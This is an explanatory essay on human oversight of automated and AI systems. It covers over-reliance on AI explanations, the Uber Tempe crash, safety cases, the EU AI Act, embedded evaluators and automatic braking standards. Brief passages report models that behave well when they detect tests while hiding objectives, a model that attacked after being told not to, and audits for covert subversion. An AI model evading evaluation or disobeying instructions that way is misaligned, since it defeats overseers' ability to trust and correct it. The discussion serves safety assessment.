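### When explanations make people accept wrong answers

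Many earlier experiments had found that people decide better when an AI explains its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Anything that persuades people to accept more advice will raise their accuracy in such a study, even if they understand nothing about the AI.

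Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people and chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

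On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the highlighted words reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over confidence alone on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help.

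One reason may be that highlighted words tell readers little they would not get from the review itself. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed the data on reviews and found that none of the explanations offered much information the participants lacked. It also reanalysed a study on detecting deceptive text, in which all three kinds of explanation did improve people's decisions.

Whether people catch an AI's mistakes also depends on how much effort checking takes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, studied this in five maze experiments with 731 people. A simulated AI suggested which exit a maze led to and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could find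 the mistake.

The researchers measured over-reliance, the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted. Highlighting the route reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. Checking the route is as hard as solving a small maze but far easier than solving a large one. When the AI described its route in words ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace onto the maze, the explanation no longer helped. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

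Mazes are an unusually favourable case because the explanation contains everything needed to check the answer. A saliency map shows a doctor which part of a scan influenced a network, but the doctor still has to read the whole scan to find out whether the diagnosis is right.

Designers can also force people to think for themselves, for instance by making them wait before they see the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which this reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but also of good advice. Participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

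### Fluent explanations from language models

A language model can write a plausible argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured false trust, the share of answers people judged correct that were wrong. People who read a model's full reasoning judged 64.5% of its answers correct, and 41.9% of those were wrong. People who read a summary of the reasoning judged 58.5% correct, and 43.6% of those were wrong. False trust was lowest when the explanation gave both the strengths and the weaknesses of an answer.

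People check reasoning less carefully when they agree with its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who agreed with a model's answer were less likely to find errors the researchers had inserted into its reasoning. Missing steps were the hardest to detect, because an omission leaves no incorrect statement to notice.

Two other experiments with language models compared an explanation with the prediction alone:

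- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people saw the AI's prediction first and its explanation afterwards. When the prediction was wrong, they were right about 34% of the time both before and after the explanation. When it was correct, their accuracy went from 65% to 62%, a difference that may be chance.
- In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of participants who saw only the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations written to persuade.

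In meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, people tend to decide better with an AI's predictions and explanations than alone, but most of the benefit seems to come from the predictions.

### Why it is hard to monitor a system that rarely fails

People in these experiments made a decision every minute or so, whereas someone supervising an automated car or a power plant may wait weeks before the system needs help. Automation complacency is the tendency of such supervisors to monitor the system too little and so miss its failures or respond late. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that it affects both experts and novices, and that it is more likely when the system is highly reliable, particularly if nothing explains the system's behaviour. Explanations may therefore help supervisors, although even when a system is unreliable, people monitoring it detect fewer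 errors than people doing the task by hand.

According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, several studies have shown that people cannot sustain effective attention for hours while waiting for rare, unpredictable events. Experience adds to this problem by making watching seem less necessary, since each week without a failure is good evidence that the system usually works. If a system needs rescuing once in 1,000 hours, someone who supervises it for 40 hours a week will see a failure about twice a year. If engineers make it ten times as reliable, the same person will see one about every five years.

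A more reliable system can be more dangerous under human supervision if its operator becomes less vigilant. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 hours and its operator catches 95% of the failures. On average, one failure gets past both every 20,000 hours. If an improved version fails only once in 5,000 hours, but the operator has relaxed and catches only half the failures, one gets past both every 10,000 hours, which is twice as often. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the system's failures and the operator's are independent, although both may do worse on a dark road late at night.

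### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software computed as the car approached at about 44 miles per hour.

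| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere, or along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
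| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors had detected her in time. The software normally used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but it discarded them whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept treating her as a new object that had not yet moved. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

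By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could avoid her only by braking harder than Uber allowed the software to brake. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so the software suppressed braking for one second in such an emergency. This gave it time to confirm the hazard and gave the operator time to take over, but it did not alert the operator when the second began. When the second ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash. The software was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alarm and started to slow the car gently. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

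The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency brake, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car had no way to choose between conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its brake avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real brake might have done worse. Volvo's system would also have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact.

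The operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent about a third of the driving time looking towards it. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It gave her distraction as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's weak safety culture. Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars about five months earlier, and its managers rarely checked the in-car videos of operators.

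The operator knew a good deal about the system. Uber's three-week training covered the system's limitations and included practice with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. Operators were taught to keep their hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake. On the road, a tablet showed her the route and the car's movement. It did not alert her in the seconds before the crash, although the software's classification of the object ahead kept changing.

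Showing the driver every classification would probably not have helped. The table above takes longer to read than the 5.6 seconds it covers, and she would not have been watching the road while reading it.

### What an operator can use

Operators can learn a system's limits before they start work. In Tempe, two important limits were that the software did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks and that it would not brake immediately in an emergency. An operator who understands both has good reason to watch for pedestrians everywhere and to brake without waiting for the car. But this knowledge helps only while the operator is paying attention. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* warns that training may not be enough to prevent complacency in partly automated cars. Drivers can also defeat some attention monitors by hanging an object on the steering wheel.

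Knowing the conditions under which a system fails also helps, if people can recognise them. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, taught people which kinds of question a language model tends to get wrong. The lessons made them better at anticipating its errors but showed no benefit on the usual measure, the joint accuracy of person and model. Feedback might help people learn such patterns from experience, but *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found only ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance during the main task.

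Operators can use information about a system's current state to identify which case needs attention. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 people received advice from one of five simulated AIs. Four of the AIs were right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People's accuracy after advice ranged from 67% to 78% across these four groups, and was higher when the AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers better. People who had the fifth AI, which was right only 55% of the time, also reached 78%. Each group had only 21 to 23 members, so the exact figures are uncertain.

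A warning about the current state has to come early and be right fairly often. In Tempe, an alert when braking suppression began would have given someone looking at a phone 1.2 seconds to look up, understand the danger and act. An alert triggered by the changing classifications could have come about two seconds sooner. Nobody can tell from this crash how often such an alert would sound on an ordinary drive, and operators who hear many false alarms may start to ignore them.

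Formulas, weights and logs of classifications are mostly useful to engineers, who can spend weeks studying a few seconds of driving. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's automatic braking switched on. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman without the operator's help.

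## Criteria for handing a critical task to a machine

Delegating a task to a machine means giving it the authority to act without a person approving each action. Somebody has to decide which tasks to delegate before a system goes into service. Uber, for example, let its software drive but left emergency braking largely to the operator, who was poorly prepared for such an urgent task. Engineers, regulators and companies in very different fields use much the same criteria to make these decisions.

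| Criterion | Favours delegation | Favours keeping a person in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A failure costs time or money | A failure can kill |
| Reversibility | Someone can undo the action | The action is final |
| Time to intervene | A person would react too late | A person has minutes or days |
| Checkable outputs | Someone can verify each output cheaply | Errors come to light late or never |
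| Bounded conditions | The inputs are few and familiar | Almost anything may turn up |
| Human alternative | People do the task worse | People do the task better |
| Responsibility | A named party answers for harm | Nobody clearly does |

The criteria often conflict. If a reactor needs to shut down and doesn't, the harm may be severe and permanent, which is a reason to leave the decision to a person, but the operators may have only seconds to act. Engineers automate the shutdown because an unnecessary one does little harm beyond the lost electricity. They leave the restart to people, who have plenty of time to decide.

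### Dividing up the task

Much of this thinking comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. At the lowest level the computer offers no help, and at the highest it acts without consulting anyone. In between, it might suggest an action, act once a person approves, or act unless a person vetoes the action within a set time.

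"A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) judges a design first by its effect on the people who still work with the system, meaning their workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Reliability and the consequences of a wrong action are secondary criteria. This order makes sense because even a reliable machine sometimes fails, and a person may then have to take over. Loss of skill is easy to overlook. A pharmacist who has not worked out a dose by hand for five years is a weaker backup than when the hospital installed the machine.

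The machine's performance also needs to be measured against human performance, because people judge the comparison badly. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a US Army report, describes operators who neglect automated aids that would help them and others who rely on aids too much.

AI agents complicate the choice because a single task can involve many kinds of action. An airline might let an agent search for flights freely, issue refunds of up to $50 without approval, and ask a person about larger ones. The payment system should enforce that limit, because an instruction to the agent is weaker protection. Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even after Järviniemi and colleagues had told it not to.

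Success at one task is also a poor guide to success at another. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex management problem correctly. Models have improved greatly since that experiment, but the easy questions that Kelly and colleagues collected show that models still have unexpected gaps. Konrad and colleagues conclude that approval should cover one use in one setting, never a model in general.

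### Reducing a risk that is already small

British safety law adds another test. An employer must make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), even when they are already fairly low. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when a roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal interpreted this to mean that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

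Suppose a machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing its operator, and will run for 20 years. The expected toll is 0.002 deaths. If a life is valued at £2 million, removing the risk is worth £4,000, so a guard that costs £10,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the employer would probably still have to fit it, because £10,000 is not grossly more than £4,000, but could refuse a guard that costs £1 million.

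To show that no reasonable improvement remains, engineers have to know what they could change. They can go through a readable design part by part. If the system is an opaque network, they can list safeguards around it and possible retraining, but they can't say much about how either would affect the faults inside. Rudin's proposal to ban some opaque models where an equally accurate readable one exists follows similar reasoning.

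### Comparing expected harm

A simple product combines several of the criteria:

expected harm per use = p × u × H

Here p is the probability of a failure, u is the share of failures that nobody catches in time, and H is the average harm from an uncaught failure. Take a hospital that is thinking of letting a program set drug doses. Its pharmacists get 200 doses wrong in every 100,000 prescriptions, and nurses catch 90% of these errors. One uncaught error in ten causes a serious injury, so the present arrangement causes two serious injuries per 100,000 prescriptions. (All these numbers are invented.)

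In a trial of 10,000 prescriptions, the program makes ten errors. That is half the pharmacists' rate, but nurses trust the program more than the pharmacists and catch only 70% of its errors. The ranges below are 90% confidence intervals.

| Arrangement | Errors per 100,000 | Share not caught | Serious injuries per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 200 | 10% | 2 |
| Program, after the short trial | 54 to 170 | 30% | 1.6 to 5.1 |
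| Program, after the supplier opens its full record | 80 to 124 | 30% | 2.4 to 3.7 |
| The same, with the patient's weight on display | 80 to 124 | 15% | 1.2 to 1.9 |

After the trial, the hospital can't tell whether the program is safer than its pharmacists. The supplier then discloses the program's full record of 60 errors in 60,000 prescriptions. The error rate is still one in 1,000, but the estimated range of injuries is narrower and now lies entirely above the pharmacists' two. The disclosure hasn't made anyone safer yet, but it gives the hospital reason to refuse the program.

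The record also shows that many of the errors come from a wrong body weight. The supplier changes the screen so that the nurse sees the weight used to calculate each dose, and nurses now catch 85% of the errors. This halves u and makes the program the safer choice.

The hospital has to measure that effect, because showing people more can also make them worse at catching errors, as it did with the apartment prices. It also can't treat p and u as independent, because the nurses may become less alert if the supplier makes errors rarer.

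### Where averages mislead

Two systems with the same expected harm can fail in very different ways. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run a copy of the same program. In one case, each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down in a given year, independently of the rest. In the other, every copy contains the same fault, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that something, such as a date the software can't handle, triggers it in all of them.

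| | Independent breakdowns | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average breakdowns per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with none | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more in a year | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of 20 clean years in a row | 1 in 500 million | 98% |

Twenty years without a failure is therefore almost no evidence against a shared fault. Such a fault also does more harm when it appears, because a hospital whose program fails can borrow pharmacists from the next town only if the program there hasn't failed at the same time.

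The average is even less useful when the harm could be catastrophic. A machine with a one in a million chance each year of killing a million people has the same expected toll as a machine that kills one worker every year. But investigators can study the first worker's death and repair that machine before it kills many more.

Very small calculated probabilities usually understate the risk, because the analysis behind them may be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the yearly chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a mistake and the true figure is one in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Outside reviewers who can read the analysis may reduce that 1%, but refining the original calculation will not. The FAA's refusal to accept a catastrophe from a single failure, whatever its calculated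 probability, makes sense for the same reason.

### Safety cases

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given context. A common format divides it into claims, which are statements that are true or false, evidence, which a reader can inspect, and arguments, which explain why the evidence supports the claims.

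For the dosing program, the top claim might be that on adult wards it will cause fewer than two serious injuries per 100,000 prescriptions. Three smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 dose in 800 is wrong | Next year's prescriptions will resemble past ones | 60 errors in 60,000 prescriptions |
| Nurses catch at least 85% of errors | Nurses will check as carefully as they did in the trial | A ward trial with planted errors |
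| At most 1 uncaught error in 10 causes serious injury | The recorded errors are typical of future ones | Doctors' review of the 60 errors |

Multiplying the three limits gives 1.9 injuries per 100,000, so the top claim follows if the others hold. A reviewer should spend most of their time on the middle column. If the trial planted an error in every twentieth prescription, the nurses had a reason to stay alert that they won't have when only one prescription in 1,000 contains an error. The first argument fails if the hospital starts treating children. Sixty errors are also too few to rule out the program making a rare, deadly one.

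Lee and colleagues explain why this is harder for AI than for a railway signal. Developers discover many of a large model's abilities only after training it, so they cannot list its hazards from a specification. Often no correct answer exists to test against, so developers have to argue in the case that the system is no worse than an existing practice that nobody certified. An outside supplier may also update the model without notice, so the evidence describes a system the hospital no longer uses. Lee and colleagues want developers to keep revising the case as new test results and incidents come in.

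A safety case can also be a formality. Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when one of them caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years.

### Must anyone understand the system first?

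Some people would also require that somebody understand how a system reaches its outputs before anyone relies on it for a critical task. They point to weaknesses in all the other evidence. Testing cannot show that a system fails as rarely as the most dangerous uses require. The asthma rule would have passed any test on held-out patients. A model that can detect a test may behave well only during the test. Monitoring reveals a fault after it has caused a failure, which is too late for the first victims. They also argue that someone who is refused a loan cannot dispute the bank's reason if nobody knows what it was.

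Konrad and colleagues call this demand the open-box fallacy. They accept that looking inside a model produces useful evidence, and object only to making it the decisive condition. They argue that understanding a model is unnecessary where people can check its outputs independently. For instance, nobody needs to know how Claude found a proof if a proof checker accepts it. They also argue that understanding is not enough, since a bank may use a credit model that anyone can read and still offer no appeal to people it wrongly turns down.

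They would approve a use of AI if it meets six conditions:

- The approval covers a stated use in a stated setting.
- Someone independent can check the outputs.
- Someone monitors the system after release.
- A named party is responsible for it.
- People affected by a decision can obtain reasons and appeal.
- The authorities have fixed in advance what would make them restrict or withdraw approval.

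Each condition scores one or zero, and the lowest score decides, so excellent test results cannot make up for a missing appeal process. Konrad and colleagues rate five fields on the six conditions, and each field has at least one low rating. Medicine and credit do worst on monitoring, hiring on withdrawal of approval, and autonomous vehicles on appeals by people such as pedestrians. Criminal justice has four low ratings. The ratings are only illustrative, but if a low rating counted as zero, none of the five fields would qualify for approval.

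They cite a review of 692 AI medical devices that US regulators had approved, which found a prospective study of performance after release for only 62 of them (9%). This supports their view that monitoring is the neglected part, but it also weakens their case, because the monitoring they would rely on instead of understanding mostly does not exist yet.

They also cite Basu and colleagues' doubtful 53-point gap as proof that understanding a model doesn't give people control over it. But that experiment was about correcting a model's answers. An official deciding whether to approve a model doesn't need to correct its answers, since a reliable sign of trouble is enough reason to refuse.

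The best objection to Konrad and colleagues' view concerns a model with a hidden objective that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test. They concede that inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect such a model, and that it is necessary where no other signal is reliable. This is a large concession because the newest general-purpose models often do detect signs of a test. The remaining dispute is mainly about which systems lack any other reliable signal.

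They have firmer answers to other critics. If nobody can check a system's outputs in some field, it should not act alone there, though a responsible person may still take its advice. If a model is free to download, the duties fall on each organisation that uses it for consequential tasks. That works for a hospital, but it does little about harm that a model does inside the company still developing it, before anyone has applied for approval.

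### How far the comparison with surgeons goes

Konrad and colleagues compare AI mainly to surgeons. Hospitals and licensing bodies let a surgeon operate without having a theory of her brain. They rely on training, examinations, supervised practice, records of results, liability and the power to take away her licence. They also approve her for a certain kind of work, which fits the argument for approving AI one use at a time.

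However, passing an examination is better evidence of a surgeon's abilities than of a model's. Examiners don't need to check whether a surgeon can count coffee mugs, because anyone who can pass the hard parts can do that too. Leading models pass very hard examinations but still get some simple questions like this wrong, so each success is weaker evidence that they can do tasks they weren't tested on.

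Surgeons also differ from one another. If one has a dangerous habit, the hospital can suspend her and her colleagues can take over her patients. A model used in 1,000 hospitals has the same flaws in all of them, and withdrawing it leaves them all short-handed at once. The supplier can also replace it overnight with a version that has no track record. A surgeon can lose her career and her savings, while a model has nothing comparable to lose. Konrad and colleagues address this last difference by holding the organisation that uses the model responsible.

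A medicine is in some ways a closer comparison. Every tablet of a drug is made to be the same, and doctors have prescribed some drugs for decades without knowing exactly how they work. Regulators approve a drug for stated uses after trials, collect reports of side effects, and can withdraw it. The comparison is limited because a machine, unlike a drug, may be able to detect that it is in a trial.

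Both comparisons assume that society can tolerate some failures and learn from them. Surgeons and drugs usually harm one patient at a time, so a licensing body that reacts to the first few cases prevents most of the damage. Where the first failure could kill thousands, evidence of safety is needed before use, and testing cannot supply enough of it. A readable design can supply some of the rest. Nobody can yet provide such a design for a large neural network, so the cautious course is to limit what the network controls. In the hospital, a few lines of ordinary code could block any dose above a fixed maximum, whatever the network recommends.

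### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns many of these criteria into law. Its high-risk category includes AI used in hiring, credit, education, policing and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act excludes military systems and leaves cars mainly to vehicle law.

Article 13, on transparency, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Under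 Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Neither transparency nor oversight in this sense requires anyone to follow a neural network's computation. A provider could meet much of Article 13 with thorough test records, so the law is closer to the position of Konrad and colleagues than to that of their opponents. But the law relies heavily on human oversight, and the experiments on over-reliance suggest that telling overseers about the problem will not prevent it.

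None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, giving as reasons that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The law firm Cooley sets out the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
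| Safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The duties will mostly not apply to systems already on the market when they begin, unless the design of those systems changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment moves machinery out of most of the high-risk rules and into its own safety regulation. It also narrows the term "safety function" to systems intended by their provider to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Convenience features therefore usually do not qualify, though Cooley notes that this is true only if their failure poses no danger.

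Providers will still have to monitor their systems after sale. According to the law firm Steptoe, the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, which leaves providers three months before the first deadline. The separate transparency duties that have applied since August 2026, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, do not help anyone predict a failure.

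### Assessors inside AI companies

Outsiders have struggled to check safety cases for leading AI models because the developers hold nearly all the evidence. Outside evaluators have usually tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing misses harm a model may do earlier, while the company uses it internally, and cannot show whether the company's own monitoring works. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's.

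In October, Anthropic began giving deep access to outside evaluators, starting with six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this access as a substitute for publishing everything, since some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that the company cannot veto METR's reports, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

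Two METR reports from November show how much such access can add. METR used a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and other unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers must take much of the evidence on trust. METR adds that much of this redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

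OpenAI announced four narrower arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November:

| Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
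| Goodfire | The internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Their work will resemble the review of a safety case because they will assess four specific claims, such as that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends assessing specific claims in general, since an outsider can try to prove them false.

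Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes fairly restrictive terms. For six weeks, its staff can read the models' unedited reasoning, transcripts of earlier tests and safety case documents. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce writes that this is not comparable to employee-like access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

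Other critics doubt that even full access would be enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it.

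Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors need an agreed standard, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that others can work out what the standards should be. On this view, the redactions matter more than they would in a bank audit, where a reader who cannot see the accounts at least knows which rules the auditor applied.

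## Vehicle braking and automated driving

Carmakers gave software control of emergency braking early because the task meets most of the criteria for delegation. The software only has to determine whether the car is about to hit something and, if so, brake. It has a second or two to act, and a driver may need most of that time just to react. Stopping is also usually safe, so a car that brakes by mistake on an empty road harms nobody.

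However, braking when there is no hazard can cause a crash if another car is close behind, so a system that braked for every possible hazard would injure some people while saving others.

### Braking before the danger is certain

A car travelling at v metres per second, which can lose a metres per second of speed every second, needs v²/2a metres to stop. To avoid a stationary object, the software has to start braking when the time to collision is still

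v / 2a

Hard braking on a dry road slows a car at about 8.8 m/s². To avoid a collision, the software has to start braking 0.6 seconds before the car would otherwise hit at 25 miles per hour, and 1.3 seconds before at 50. At higher speeds, the software therefore has to decide while there is more time left for the danger to pass by itself.

Suppose a pedestrian walks into the path of a car travelling at 37 miles per hour and would be hit by the middle of its bumper. To avoid the collision, the car must brake about 0.95 seconds before impact, when the pedestrian still has 1.3 metres to walk. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, the pedestrian is then 0.4 metres to one side of it and could still stop. The software therefore has to brake before the pedestrian is in front of the car, which means it will sometimes brake for people who were about to stop at the kerb.

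### Rating both failures under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers who apply it imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate it on three scales:

- Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries likely to kill).
- Exposure runs from E1 (a situation most drivers meet less than once a year) to E4 (one they meet on almost every trip).
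- Controllability runs from C1 (at least 99% of the people involved could avoid the harm) to C3 (fewer than 90% could).

Adding the three digits gives the integrity level. A total of 10 means level D (the strictest), 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For lower totals, ordinary quality management is enough. The ratings here are illustrative, and carmakers' own analyses differ.

| Failure | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
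|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking for no reason at motorway speed, with a car close behind | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Brief, weaker braking in the same situation | S2 | E4 | C2 | B |
| No braking for a pedestrian whom the driver has not noticed | S3 | E1 | C3 | A |
| No braking for a pedestrian, in a car with no driver | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |

In an ordinary car, a miss gets a mild rating because the driver is supposed to be braking anyway and seldom fails to. A false stop gets a severe rating because the driver behind can do little about it. Carmakers therefore have a reason to limit how hard and how long the software may brake, even though these limits lead to more misses. A driverless car meets pedestrians on nearly every city trip and has no driver to brake if the software doesn't, so the rating for a miss rises from A to D.

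The standard's target for level D is less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. Engineers may split a level D requirement between two channels developed to level B if they can show that the channels are independent. The emergency-brake fault tree showed how important this independence is.

### When nothing is broken

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but an automatic braking system can also work as specified and still stop the car for a shadow. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers applying it look for the limits of the sensors and algorithms, and for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a steel plate on the road, that turn a limit into a hazard. They also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver reading messages because they expect the car to brake.

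The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Under it, developers address known hazards by redesigning the system, restricting its use or testing to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They search for unknown hazards through simulation, varied road tests and monitoring after sale, though no method can show how many remain. Reflective strips on a pedestrian's clothes, for example, became a known hazard when IIHS tested them.

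ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, extends both standards to components that use machine learning. For a pedestrian detector, the developer must specify what the training and test data need to cover (wheelchair users, crouching children, people in the dark), check the data against those requirements, and argue from evidence that the remaining errors are tolerable. The developer must also plan for monitoring the component in use. These requirements make the training data and test record more open to review, though they don't require anyone to interpret the network's weights.

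### The American braking rule

US regulators took a different route and mostly test the finished car. The current text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires brakes to respond to vehicles ahead at speeds of about 6 to 90 miles per hour and to pedestrians at about 6 to 45. On the test track, the car has to avoid all contact. NHTSA may pick any speed within these ranges:

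| Obstacle | Car's speed in miles per hour, driver not braking | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle | 6–50 | Day |
| Vehicle moving at 12 miles per hour | 25–50 | Day |
| Vehicle that starts to brake | 31 or 50 | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right | 6–37 | Day and dark |
| Adult crossing from the left | 6–37 | Day |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 6–31 | Day |
| Adult standing in the lane | 6–34 | Day and dark |
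| Adult walking along the lane | 6–40 | Day and dark |

In further tests at up to 62 miles per hour, a machine presses the brake pedal too gently, and the software has to add force.

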